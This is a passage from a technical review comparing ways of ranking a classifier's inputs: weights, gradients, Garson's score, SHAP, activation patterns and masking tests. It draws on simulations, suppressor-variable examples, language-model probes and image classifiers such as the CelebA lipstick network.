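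The experiment used a network of ten hidden units that squared their sums instead of applying a ReLU, trained for a million steps. The cosine similarity with the neural feature matrix was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 for the average gradient outer product. The gradients give the useful ranking of inputs for explaining this network's typical decisions, and the column norms are badly misleading for that purpose. The weights help in checking what the network might do in an unusual case, because they reveal a strong dependence on $x_3$ and $x_4$ that the average gradient nearly hides.

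## Simulated data in which the important inputs are known

In the task with the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, it was easy to see why weights and gradients disagreed because the task's designers chose the target. In studies with simulated data, researchers likewise choose the rule that produces the labels, then train networks on the resulting cases and check whether a score ranks the inputs correctly. They still have to decide what makes one input more important than another, and that decision can determine which score performs best.

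### Two simulations with opposite winners

An earlier comparison of eight ways to rank a network's inputs used a real ecological dataset, in which nobody knew the true order. Olden and colleagues therefore generated many random datasets from numerical relationships they had defined. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's score, the method ecologists used most, came last. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the other methods found the first few important inputs or none.

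In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) found the opposite, with Garson's score doing better than connection weights in every simulated sample. Fischer argues that most earlier comparisons share methodological shortcomings, and designed the simulation to avoid them.

Both results can be right if the two papers mean different things by importance. Suppose the rule is

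$$y = |x_1| + 0.5\,x_2$$

where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU network can compute this exactly with two hidden units per input:

$$y = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, -x_1) + 0.5\max(0, x_2) - 0.5\max(0, -x_2)$$

The connection-weight scores are 0 for input 1 and 1 for input 2. The Garson score that includes the output weights reverses the order, giving 0.67 for input 1 and 0.33 for input 2. The connection-weight order is right if importance means correlation with $y$, which is 0.64 for input 2 and zero for input 1, because large negative values of input 1 raise $y$ as much as large positive ones. Garson's order is right if importance means the share of the variation in $y$ that an input produces, since input 1 produces 59% of it.

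Fischer's full title refers to "unique contributions" to a "nonlinear regression function", which is closer to the second definition, so this explanation of the conflict is plausible but not established. The two papers may also have used different formulas under Garson's name.

Signed sums work better when an input pushes the output in only one direction. In the four-unit network described earlier that computes $x_1$ exactly, the irrelevant second input gets a connection-weight score of zero but half of the total Garson score. Users of a real classifier usually don't know which kind of relationship it has learned, so neither simulation is enough to choose a formula.

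Connection weights can also fail badly when the true rule is a plain weighted sum. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, generated a time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

$$x_t = 0.3\,x_{t-1} - 0.6\,x_{t-4} - 0.5\,x_{t-9} + \text{noise}$$

One network had only the three correct inputs and no hidden units, and its scores of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56 were close to the true coefficients. A second network had the 15 preceding values as inputs and two hidden units. Its scores for the three correct inputs were 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99, but its largest scores, 3.50 and 3.53, were for $x_{t-12}$ and $x_{t-13}$, which are not in the rule.

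All 15 inputs come from the same series, so differences in scale can't explain this. The two networks' errors were almost the same (0.544 and 0.542), and their predictions nearly overlapped when plotted. A network that really responded so strongly to $x_{t-12}$ and $x_{t-13}$ would have made very different predictions. A likely explanation is that a hidden unit was on the flat part of its curve, as in the dye network.

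To avoid such errors, Kingston and colleagues compare each score with chance, using a variant of a procedure by Olden and Jackson. They shuffle the targets, retrain the network many times and keep an input only if its score exceeds 95% of the scores it gets with shuffled targets. They then remove the inputs that fail and repeat the procedure. With two different training algorithms, this left exactly the three correct inputs. The procedure requires the training data and many rounds of training, so it is less convenient than reading a weight file.

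Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, measure importance by randomising one input at a time, without using the weights. The method is closely related to permutation importance. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and strongly correlated relationships, it ranked the inputs correctly every time and did as well as connection weights or better. Because it runs the network on cases, it takes account of which hidden units are active.

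### Suppressor variables

The definitions of importance conflict most clearly over suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model to cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain them with two sensors that record brain activity. The classifier has to tell which of two experimental conditions a person is in. Let $s$ be +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and let $d$ be a disturbance such as the heartbeat:

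$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second input from the first leaves $s$, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A chart of these weights shows two bars of equal length, although the second sensor records only the heartbeat, which doesn't depend on the condition.

Suppose $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Input 1 alone then identifies the condition in 63% of cases, input 2 alone in 50% (no better than guessing), and both together in 100%.

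Standardising the weights doesn't solve the problem. Here the standardised weights are 3.16 and −3.00, and with only these two inputs the suppressor's is always slightly smaller in magnitude. But if two sensors record $s + d$, each with its own tiny error, and a third records $d$, the best weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The standardised weights are then about 1.6, 1.6 and −3, so the suppressor ranks first with or without standardising.

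You also can't tell from a weight's sign whether its input differs between the classes. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on input 1 and the same average on input 2, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives input 2 a positive weight twice that of input 1. Adding input 2 raises accuracy from 93% to 99%, even though input 2 is useless by itself. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a simpler example. If one brain connection equals the label minus noise and another equals the noise, both get a weight of +1.

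Misreading such weights could do harm. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question, and might miss tissue that is involved in it because sensors that record the signal can have small weights.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model gives sex a weight to correct for this difference. A clinician who sees that weight could wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

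### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction in which a classifier works. It goes backwards, from the measurements to the condition that produced them, and its weights describe how to extract the signal. Finding out where the signal appears requires a forward model, which describes each input as a multiple of the signal plus noise:

$$x_i = a_i\,s + \varepsilon_i$$

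The numbers $a_i$ form the activation pattern. For a linear classifier, they can be calculated from the weights and the data in three steps.

1. Take the classifier's output, $\hat s = \sum_j w_j x_j$, as the estimate of the signal.
2. Fit each input as a multiple of this output. The best-fitting multiple is $a_i = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat s)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$.
3. Replace $\hat s$ in the covariance by the weighted sum. With $\Sigma$ for the table of covariances between the inputs, this gives

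$$a = \frac{\Sigma\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the example with the heartbeat, the two conditions are equally common, so the variance of $s$ is 1. If the variance of $d$ is $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Sigma\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The suppressor gets exactly zero, however strong the heartbeat is. The same calculation gives zero to input 2 in the example where its weight is twice as large.

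The activation pattern also depends on the units of the inputs, but in the opposite direction from the weights. Converting age from years to months divides its weight by 12 and multiplies its entry in the pattern by 12. Dividing each entry by the input's standard deviation removes this dependence, but it also lowers the score of an input that carries the signal along with a lot of noise.

Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method that is optimal when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariances. Its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so one could get the same ranking by averaging each input within each class and subtracting, without looking at the classifier.

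### Attribution methods on data with suppressors

Running the network on actual cases doesn't by itself prevent this error. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what many methods do with one informative input and one suppressor. Both inputs contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The weights of the best classifier then have the ratio

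$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

A suppressor therefore needs shared noise to get any weight, and it gets a large one if the shared noise is strong or the suppressor itself is measured on a small scale. For one setting that they use ($c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$), their formulas and the covariance formula for the pattern give these scores:

| Score | Input 1 | Input 2 (suppressor) |
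|---|---|---|
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, replacing absent inputs regardless of the known ones | 0.70 × $x_1$ | −0.71 × $x_2$ |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance, with squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern, as covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, also assign importance to the suppressor. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would flip the decision. SHAP does so even when absent inputs are replaced with values that are plausible given the known ones, and the suppressor's score then depends on the value of input 1.

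Besides the activation pattern, a few other methods give zero, including FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with the value of one input. Wilming and colleagues say this is because these methods use the correlations in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of SHAP with plausible values also uses them but doesn't give zero.

The earlier paper by Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested the methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal appears as two blobs, at the top left and bottom left. A disturbance unrelated to the class appears at the top left and top right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and split each dataset into 800 images for training and 200 for validation. At the highest signal strength, logistic regression was almost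 perfectly accurate.

Each method's score is its AUROC, which here is the chance that a pixel containing the signal gets a higher score than one without it. At the highest signal strength, the activation pattern and FIRM came close to the perfect score of 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern to neural networks. SHAP did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while guessing would give 0.5.

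As the theory predicts, the weights were substantial in the top right corner, which contained only the disturbance. They were still a better guide than some other methods. When Wilming and colleagues scored the neural-network methods image by image, the gradient, which equals the weights in a linear classifier, came third, behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Permutation importance was higher in the top right corner than in the corner with only the signal.

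These results depend on how the benchmark defines importance. It counts an input as important only if the input is statistically related to the label, so any importance a method assigns to the top right corner counts as an error, even though the best classifier has to use that corner. A low score therefore shows that a method locates the signal poorly, but the method may still correctly describe what the classifier does.

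### Extending the pattern to nonlinear classifiers

In a nonlinear network, no single set of weights describes every case. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) therefore compute a separate pattern for each case in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around the case, for example with LIME. It then calculates how each input varies with that linear model's output, giving more influence to training cases similar to the one being explained.

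They illustrate the method with two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, a disturbance $d$ and three inputs:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is positive if the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier removes the disturbance from both inputs and looks at the sign of

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, it is $(-1, 1, 2)$, so the suppressor has the steepest gradient of the three. PatternLocal multiplies these slopes by the covariances of $x_3$ with the three inputs, which are $\sigma_d^2$, $-\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$. The result for the suppressor is

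$$\sigma_d^2\,\big(s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2)\big) = 0$$

This derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it works only if the comparison includes cases from a wide area. Very close to a single case, all inputs vary by about the same amount and almost independently, so the pattern reverts to the linear model's slopes. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, the suppressor's score was close to zero.

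The example also shows a weakness in the linear benchmark's definition of importance. None of the three inputs is related to the label on its own, just as neither coin toss was in the earlier example, so the definition would rule out $x_1$ and $x_2$ along with the suppressor, even though only $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry the signals.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in which small block shapes determine the class. Smoothing the background noise turned some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could also move and rotate against smoothed noise, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods, but two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the classifier, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't prove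 that a method explains the classifier. In brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges, the filters failed in the examples shown and PatternLocal matched the lesions better.

The researchers also tuned every method's settings so that its maps matched the known shapes on a separate set of images. Users with real data can't do this, because they don't know which inputs are important. PatternLocal needs training cases similar to the one being explained, and the images must be aligned so that a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each.

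### What the weights get right and the pattern hides

A weight on a suppressor correctly shows that the classifier uses that input. In the heartbeat example, losing the second sensor cuts accuracy from 100% to 63%. A pattern that gives this sensor a score of zero would badly mislead an engineer deciding which sensors need a backup. The weight measures sensitivity, and it is a mistake to read it as information about the label.

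The pattern is misleading in the opposite way when an input carries the signal but the classifier does not use it. If a third sensor records exactly the same values as the first and the classifier is unchanged, the weights are 1, −1 and 0, and the pattern is 1, 0 and 1. The third sensor therefore appears important, although the classifier does not use it.

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, show why this happens in general. If the inputs have a mean of zero, the pattern over $N$ cases equals

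$$a = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} x^{(n)}\,\hat s^{(n)}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\hat s^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

The formula uses only the inputs and the predictions. Two models that make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if their weights differ, and two models that both predict well have similar patterns.

Mauri and colleagues showed this with linear models that predict people's age from brain scans. They trained two models on 2,600 people, forcing all weights outside a chosen region to zero. One model could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the other only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6% of those of a model that could use the whole image. The two models' patterns looked very similar and also covered the areas that the models couldn't use. These models predict a number instead of a class, but the formula is the same for a linear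 classifier's output.

This weakens one argument for PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate the pattern from the model's output instead of the true label so that it explains the model rather than the task. But when a model is nearly always right, its output and the label contain almost the same information, and so do the patterns calculated from them.

Weights and patterns rank the inputs the same way if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because multiplying by $\Sigma$ then changes only the overall scale. Standardising the inputs equalises their variances but does not remove their correlations.

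### Linear probes on a language model's activations

Researchers also apply this distinction to linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe might learn to detect whether a text is harmful. Its weights form a direction in the space of activations, but that direction may not be the model's own representation of harmfulness.

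Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied activations from language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained 150 probes to predict this outcome, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). In the middle of the three layers, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

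Mehrafarin and Konstas report that their probes' weights don't point along the difference between the class averages, which they attribute to the weights also cancelling noise. They therefore used averages to steer the models towards the right answer. For each question, they averaged the activations that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. Turning the model's last activation before an immediate answer in this direction raised the average accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. The baseline was ordinary prompting, not steering with the probes' weights, and building the directions required knowing the right answers.

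Weights can also be less stable than averages. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly splits its data in half and estimates a direction from each half. In one test on English text, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for the differences between class averages and 0.516 for the probe weights. For a larger model, the figures were 0.877 and 0.676. Averages can be unreliable too. In a test on Yoruba text, their agreement was only 0.105, and that of the weights was about zero. The comparison used a fixed penalty on the weights and did not choose layers for probe stability, so other settings might narrow the gap. Anyone interpreting a probe's weights can run a similar check by refitting the probe on different data.

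Which direction is better depends on what it is used for. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the probe's weights a filter, which is best for detecting a concept. They call the difference between averages a pattern, which shows how the activations change when the concept does. They prove that removing the pattern direction removes everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept, while removing the filter direction generally doesn't.

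In the two-sensor example, removing the direction of the weights, (1, −1), leaves only the sum $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2d$, which still contains the signal $s$. Removing the direction of the pattern, (1, 0), eliminates the signal and leaves only $x_2 = d$.

Fel and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a direction to represent the background in an image model, using photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training images, every water bird appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so a classifier could succeed by using only the background. To prevent this, they penalised the classifier for responding to changes along the chosen direction, then tested it on both kinds of bird in front of both backgrounds. When the direction was the filter that best separates the two backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 61% to 63%. It was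 above 94% when they used the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds. The filter detects the background well, but penalising it left the classifier free to respond to other directions in which the background changes the activations.

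## Image classifiers tested by masking the pixels that the weights pick out

In simulated images, researchers know which pixels carry the signal because they put it there. Nobody knows this for photographs, but researchers can still test a reading of the weights. If the weights single out certain pixels, changing those pixels should lower the classifier's accuracy much more than changing other parts of the image.

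### From a weight matrix to a mask

The test has four steps.

1. Compute the squared column norm of every pixel, which is the diagonal of the neural feature matrix, and draw the results as an image. This gives one picture for the whole first layer, without signs, whereas the pictures described earlier showed one hidden unit each.
2. Mark the region where the picture is brightest. This is the mask.
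3. Overwrite the marked pixels in every test image, for example with the same pixels from one fixed photograph, and leave the network unchanged.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from overwriting a different region.

The comparison matters because almost any damage to an image can cost some accuracy.

### A lipstick classifier that depends on the eyes

The best-known tests of this kind come from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, who proposed the Neural Feature Ansatz. They described their first tests in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features* (2022) and added more when they revised and retitled the paper. They used CelebA, more than 150,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with yes/no labels such as "smiling". At 96 by 96 pixels and three colours, each face gives a network 27,648 inputs. Both classes were equally common,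 so guessing would be right half the time.

One network, trained to tell whether a person is wearing lipstick, reached 90.79% accuracy. Its weight picture highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of a single person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing everyone's eyes lowered it by 27.22. The first version of the paper reports the same pattern for another lipstick network and for an earring classifier. The group also repeated the lipstick test on a Recursive Feature Machine, the method without hidden layers described earlier.

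| Classifier | Loss from replacing lips or ears | Loss from replacing eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, network in the revised paper | 3.66 | 27.22 |
| Lipstick, network in the first version | 4.87 | 35.30 |
| Lipstick, Recursive Feature Machine | 6.02 | 39.06 |
| Earrings, network in the first version | 4.53 | 22.86 |

The sizes of the masks make the earring test especially convincing. The ear mask covered 17,280 of the 27,648 inputs, more than 60% of the image, and the eye mask covered only 426.

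The lipstick result probably arises because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. In the first version, the replacement eyes belonged to a man, so the swap probably gave every face the same evidence against lipstick. A classifier that answers "no lipstick" for everyone would score 50% on this test, and the network scored 55.23%. Eyes with heavy make-up might have pushed the answers the other way. The experiment shows that the network is very sensitive to the eyes, but the size of the drop in accuracy depends partly on whose eyes the researchers pasted in. Separate error rates for the two classes would help show whether the swap pushed the answers towards "no lipstick".

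### How well the weight and gradient pictures agree

The eye mask came from gradients, not from the weights, and in the first version it came from a different model, the Recursive Feature Machine. The experiment therefore supports the weight picture only because that picture also highlighted the eyes.

For the first layer, Radhakrishnan and colleagues report correlations between the neural feature matrix and the average gradient outer product of 0.970 for neckties, 0.989 for glasses, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. The match was a product of training, since the first layer's matrix before training had a correlation below 0.001 with the trained one. (As in their tabular test, they subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights.)

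Here too, the figures compare whole matrices, but the picture of important pixels uses only the diagonal. The first version reports correlations above 0.8 between the diagonals from the networks and those from Recursive Feature Machines. These are still high, but some pixels could rank differently between the two methods.

Such pictures might also all look alike, whatever the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) warns that when a paper shows only a few maps, readers can't distinguish an informative map from a spatial prior, such as a general tendency to highlight the centre. For the faces that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, the diagonals for glasses and for moustaches had a correlation of only 0.110, so the pictures did depend on the task.

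The group also found that the largest eigenvalue of the face networks' feature matrices was far above the second largest, which helps to explain the close agreement. A gap this large means that the rows of $W$ are mostly multiples of one pattern of pixels. If they were exact multiples, every gradient would also be a multiple of that pattern, as in the network trained on a single example, and both matrices would give the same ranking of pixels. Such a network classifies a face using a single weighted sum of its pixels, much as logistic regression does. The two matrices may disagree for networks that combine several patterns, as the counterexample from Tansley and colleagues illustrates.

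### Glasses, stars and joined images

The result for the glasses classifier is what most people would expect. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, a press article about the research, describes a network that uses the upper part of the face, including the eyes and nose, and discards the lower face and hair. Daniel Beaglehole, a co-author of the research, says in the article that "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". It is easy to accept a picture without testing it when it matches expectations, but the lipstick classifier shows that expectations can be wrong.

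Researchers can avoid relying on expectations by planting a clue in the images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 photographs of planes and 53 of trucks, setting aside a fifth of them for validation. They drew a star in the upper left corner, yellow for trucks and black for planes, so its color alone was enough to identify the class. The star fits in a box of 8 by 7 pixels.

In the first version of this experiment, the clue was a 5-by-5 square, white or black depending on the class. The network soon classified nearly all its training images correctly, but its accuracy on test images was 85%. During the last 120 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to 99.68%, and the weight picture came to show the square. This change was visible in the weights but not in training accuracy, which was already close to 100%. Swapping the colours of the squares in the test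 images and counting how many predictions flip would test more directly how much the network depends on them.

Each joined image places a CIFAR-10 photograph of an object next to a handwritten MNIST digit. Every type of object always appears with the same digit, so either half is enough to identify the class. There are ten classes, so this is not a binary classifier. A network with five hidden layers of 64 units learned from 50,000 of these images, and its weight picture was bright over the digit and dark over the object. This agrees with an earlier study by another group, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), which altered similar images instead of reading weights and found that networks relied only on the digit half.

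### Keeping only the top 2% of pixels

The reverse test keeps the highlighted pixels, deletes the rest and trains a new model. In the first version of their paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with Recursive Feature Machines on six face tasks, using gradients to select between 1.4% and 3.4% of the pixels. Accuracy rose in every task, by between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points. For glasses, it rose from 90.92% to 94.06%. In the revised paper, they apply the procedure to neural networks, using the first layer's weights to select the top 2% of inputs, or 553, and training new networks from fresh starting weights.

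Classifiers of handwritten digits can also stay accurate when most pixels are removed. *Estimating Global Input Relevance and Enforcing Sparse Representations* (2024) ranks the pixels of MNIST images by trained parameters attached to the input layer. With only 14 of the 784 pixels, the network was right about 90% of the time.

High accuracy after such a cut proves that the remaining pixels contain enough information for the task, but not that the original network relied on them, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical and many other selections might work too. For the opposite test, remove and retrain, Sarpong and Commey describe the usual safeguard of comparing the result with that of deleting the same number of pixels at random. The same comparison makes sense here.

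### A laser-jet classifier interpreted without masking

*The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet* draws conclusions about physics from an image of a network's weights. A laser pulse in a thin tube of liquid produces a jet, a vapour bubble at the laser's focus, and smaller cavitation bubbles elsewhere in the tube. From 1,000 experiments, the researchers labelled the 250 fastest jets "Fast" and the 250 slowest "Slow". A network with five hidden units classified these jets from photographs taken 20 microseconds after the pulse, with an average cross-validation accuracy of 99.2%.

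Three of the five weight images were almost blank. The other two were near mirror images of each other, with positive weights where the other had negative ones, and their output weights also had opposite signs. This makes the network unusually easy to read. It uses leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative sums to 1% instead of replacing them by zero. If the two units were exact opposites, with sums $z$ and $-z$ and output weights $v$ and $-v$, together they would contribute

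$$v\,\varphi(z) - v\,\varphi(-z) = 1.01\,v z$$

which is a plain weighted sum of the pixels. The real units only approximate this, but ranking pixels by weight should be close to ranking them by gradient.

Bubbles are dark (values near 0) on a bright background (near 1), so a bubble over a pixel with a positive weight lowers the sum. In the unit that the paper interprets, a large sum favours "Slow" and a lower sum favours "Fast". The paper therefore treats positive weights as marking "Fast" positions.

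To interpret the picture, the researchers compared it with a map of where cavitation bubbles had formed and marked four regions where bubbles were common. The first three had positive weights and the fourth had almost none. They concluded that bubbles in Region 4 hardly affect the speed, although their own bubble counts complicate this conclusion.

| | Slowest quarter of jets | Fastest quarter of jets |
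|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3 | 227 |
| Region 2 | 4 | 50 |
| Region 3 | 177 | 285 |
| Region 4 | 163 | 56 |

Bubbles in Region 4 were about three times as common among the slowest jets as among the fastest, but the weights suggest that the classifier makes little use of these bubbles.

The method comes from *Image features of a splashing drop on a solid surface* (2022), which matched regions of a weight picture to parts of a splash, such as the droplets it throws off. Neither that paper nor the laser-jet study supported its interpretation with a masking test. The laser-jet researchers trained new networks on cropped photographs, which reached 90.0% accuracy with only the vapour bubble and 98.4% with only the cavitation bubbles. These accuracies indicate how much information each part contains, but they don't measure how much the original network used it.

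A masking test would be easy here. Painting over a bubble to match the background's brightness would give a realistic photograph, since many real jets have no bubble in that place. If removing the bubbles in Region 1 changed "Fast" predictions to "Slow", but removing those in Region 4 did not, that would support the paper's account of the classifier. Finding out whether a bubble in Region 1 speeds up a real jet would still require experiments on jets.

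### When the masked image is unlike any training image

An altered photograph may confuse a network simply because it looks strange. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how masked inputs outside the training distribution can systematically skew predictions, even when the relevant parts of the image remain. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common masking tests often do not reliably distinguish valid attribution maps from randomly generated ones.

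The lipstick test is less vulnerable to this problem than one that blacks out pixels, because every altered face still has eyes and lips. Swapping the lips also made the face unnatural, yet it had little effect on the classifier. But a mismatch around the eyes could be more disruptive than one around the mouth, so a better test would swap in eyes from several people, with and without make-up.

Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar to the network, but the test then measures what a new network can learn instead of what the old one used. A new lipstick network trained on faces with identical eyes could learn to use the lips, and its high accuracy would wrongly suggest that the old network hadn't needed the eyes. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify such information in the remaining pixels as a reason good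 attribution methods can look no better than chance when researchers remove the top pixels and retrain.

Cai and colleagues also find that removing the pixels with the highest scores leaves those with large negative scores, which may still show the object. Column norms avoid this problem because they have no signs, but the remaining pixels may still contain information about the object. They recommend keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. To stay closer to the original network, they also suggest freezing its hidden layers and retraining only the final layer.

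### How far the results extend

Weight pictures work well for faces in fixed positions. All pixels use the same brightness scale, so their weights can be compared without converting between units, although some pixels still vary more than others. Each column of $W$ corresponds to one pixel position, and because the faces are aligned, the same columns cover the eyes in every photograph. The networks in these tests are fully connected, with a separate weight from every pixel to every first-layer unit. Convolutional networks, which are common in image classification, apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, so their first layer has no column for an individual pixel.

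Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the lipstick test in 2025 or 2026 using a mask taken from the weights. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) also uses CelebA and finds that the mouth and jaw remain the important regions for detecting smiling in every layer. Its pictures are computed from derivatives in a different kind of model, so they support the choice of region but don't test pictures made from weights.

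Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, altered weights instead of pixels. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, they ranked every weight by size and by how much accuracy changed when they set it to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, against 10% expected by chance. Yet disturbing the largest 10% of weights together lowered accuracy by 45% to 80% in some tests, compared with 3% to 7% for random weights. When the researchers deleted the largest 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. The lasting damage was concentrated around the largest 0.1%.

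Large weights therefore matter as a group, but a weight's size is a poor guide to its individual importance. The method may explain part of this mismatch. Removing one weight from a large network usually changes few predictions, so the accuracy ranking is noisy. The size ranking also mixes layers whose scales can differ for arbitrary reasons. A column norm combines all the first-layer weights of one pixel, so it could still be reliable even where single weights are not.

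## Weight rankings and attribution rankings compared on real data

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true order of the inputs. Researchers can compute a weight ranking and an attribution ranking for the same classifier, but if the two disagree, they need another way to choose between them, such as comparing how well a new network performs with each ranking's top inputs. With photographs, people can also look at a mask and see whether it covers the eyes, but they can't check tables of blood values or shipping records this way.

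### A tumour-peptide classifier ranked in two ways

*TransNRank* (An, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network predicts which of a tumour's mutated peptides (short protein fragments) will provoke an immune response, and is meant to help design personalised cancer vaccines. Its 31 inputs per peptide include predictions of how well the peptide binds to HLA molecules, which display peptides to immune cells. The training data contained about 488,000 peptides from 57 patients, but only 82 of the peptides were positive cases.

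An and colleagues trained the network 20 times and kept the best run. For that one model, the correlation between the absolute weights in the input layer and the inputs' SHAP importance was only 0.29. The inputs whose ranks differed most between the two measures were "NetStab Rank", a predicted measure of how stably the peptide stays bound, and "Mutation at Anchor", which records whether the mutation sits where the peptide attaches to the HLA molecule. Both ranked high by SHAP and much lower by weight.

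With so few inputs, the figure of 0.29 is imprecise. Its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.58, so the two measures could be unrelated or fairly closely related. The rankings might also have been different in another of the 20 runs. A transformer's input layer is incomplete evidence anyway, because later layers mix the inputs.

Even in logistic regression, weights and SHAP can rank the inputs differently. If SHAP replaces absent inputs regardless of the known ones, input $i$ gets the score $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the input's average. Averaging the size of this score over all cases gives

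$$\text{mean}\,|\phi_i| = |w_i| \cdot \text{mean}\,|x_i - m_i|$$

A standardised weight multiplies $w_i$ by the input's standard deviation instead. The mean distance from the average is 0.80 standard deviations for a normally distributed input, but 0.20 for a yes/no input that is "yes" in 1% of cases. Two inputs with equal standardised weights can therefore differ fourfold in SHAP importance, even though the model is linear and both calculations are exact.

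This may help to explain a ranking table in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024), which uses census data to predict people's income class. Capital gains rank first both by logistic-regression weights and by SHAP. Capital losses, which most people don't have, rank fifth by weights and 11th by SHAP. (The rankings may also come from different models, which would be another reason for the gap.)

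### A metabolomics network that agrees with a linear model

The network of Mendez and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its Garson formula, gave a much more reassuring result. It used 52 urine metabolites to distinguish 43 people with stomach cancer from 40 healthy people, and had one hidden layer of two units with S-shaped functions. The inputs were standardised, so their weights could be compared directly.

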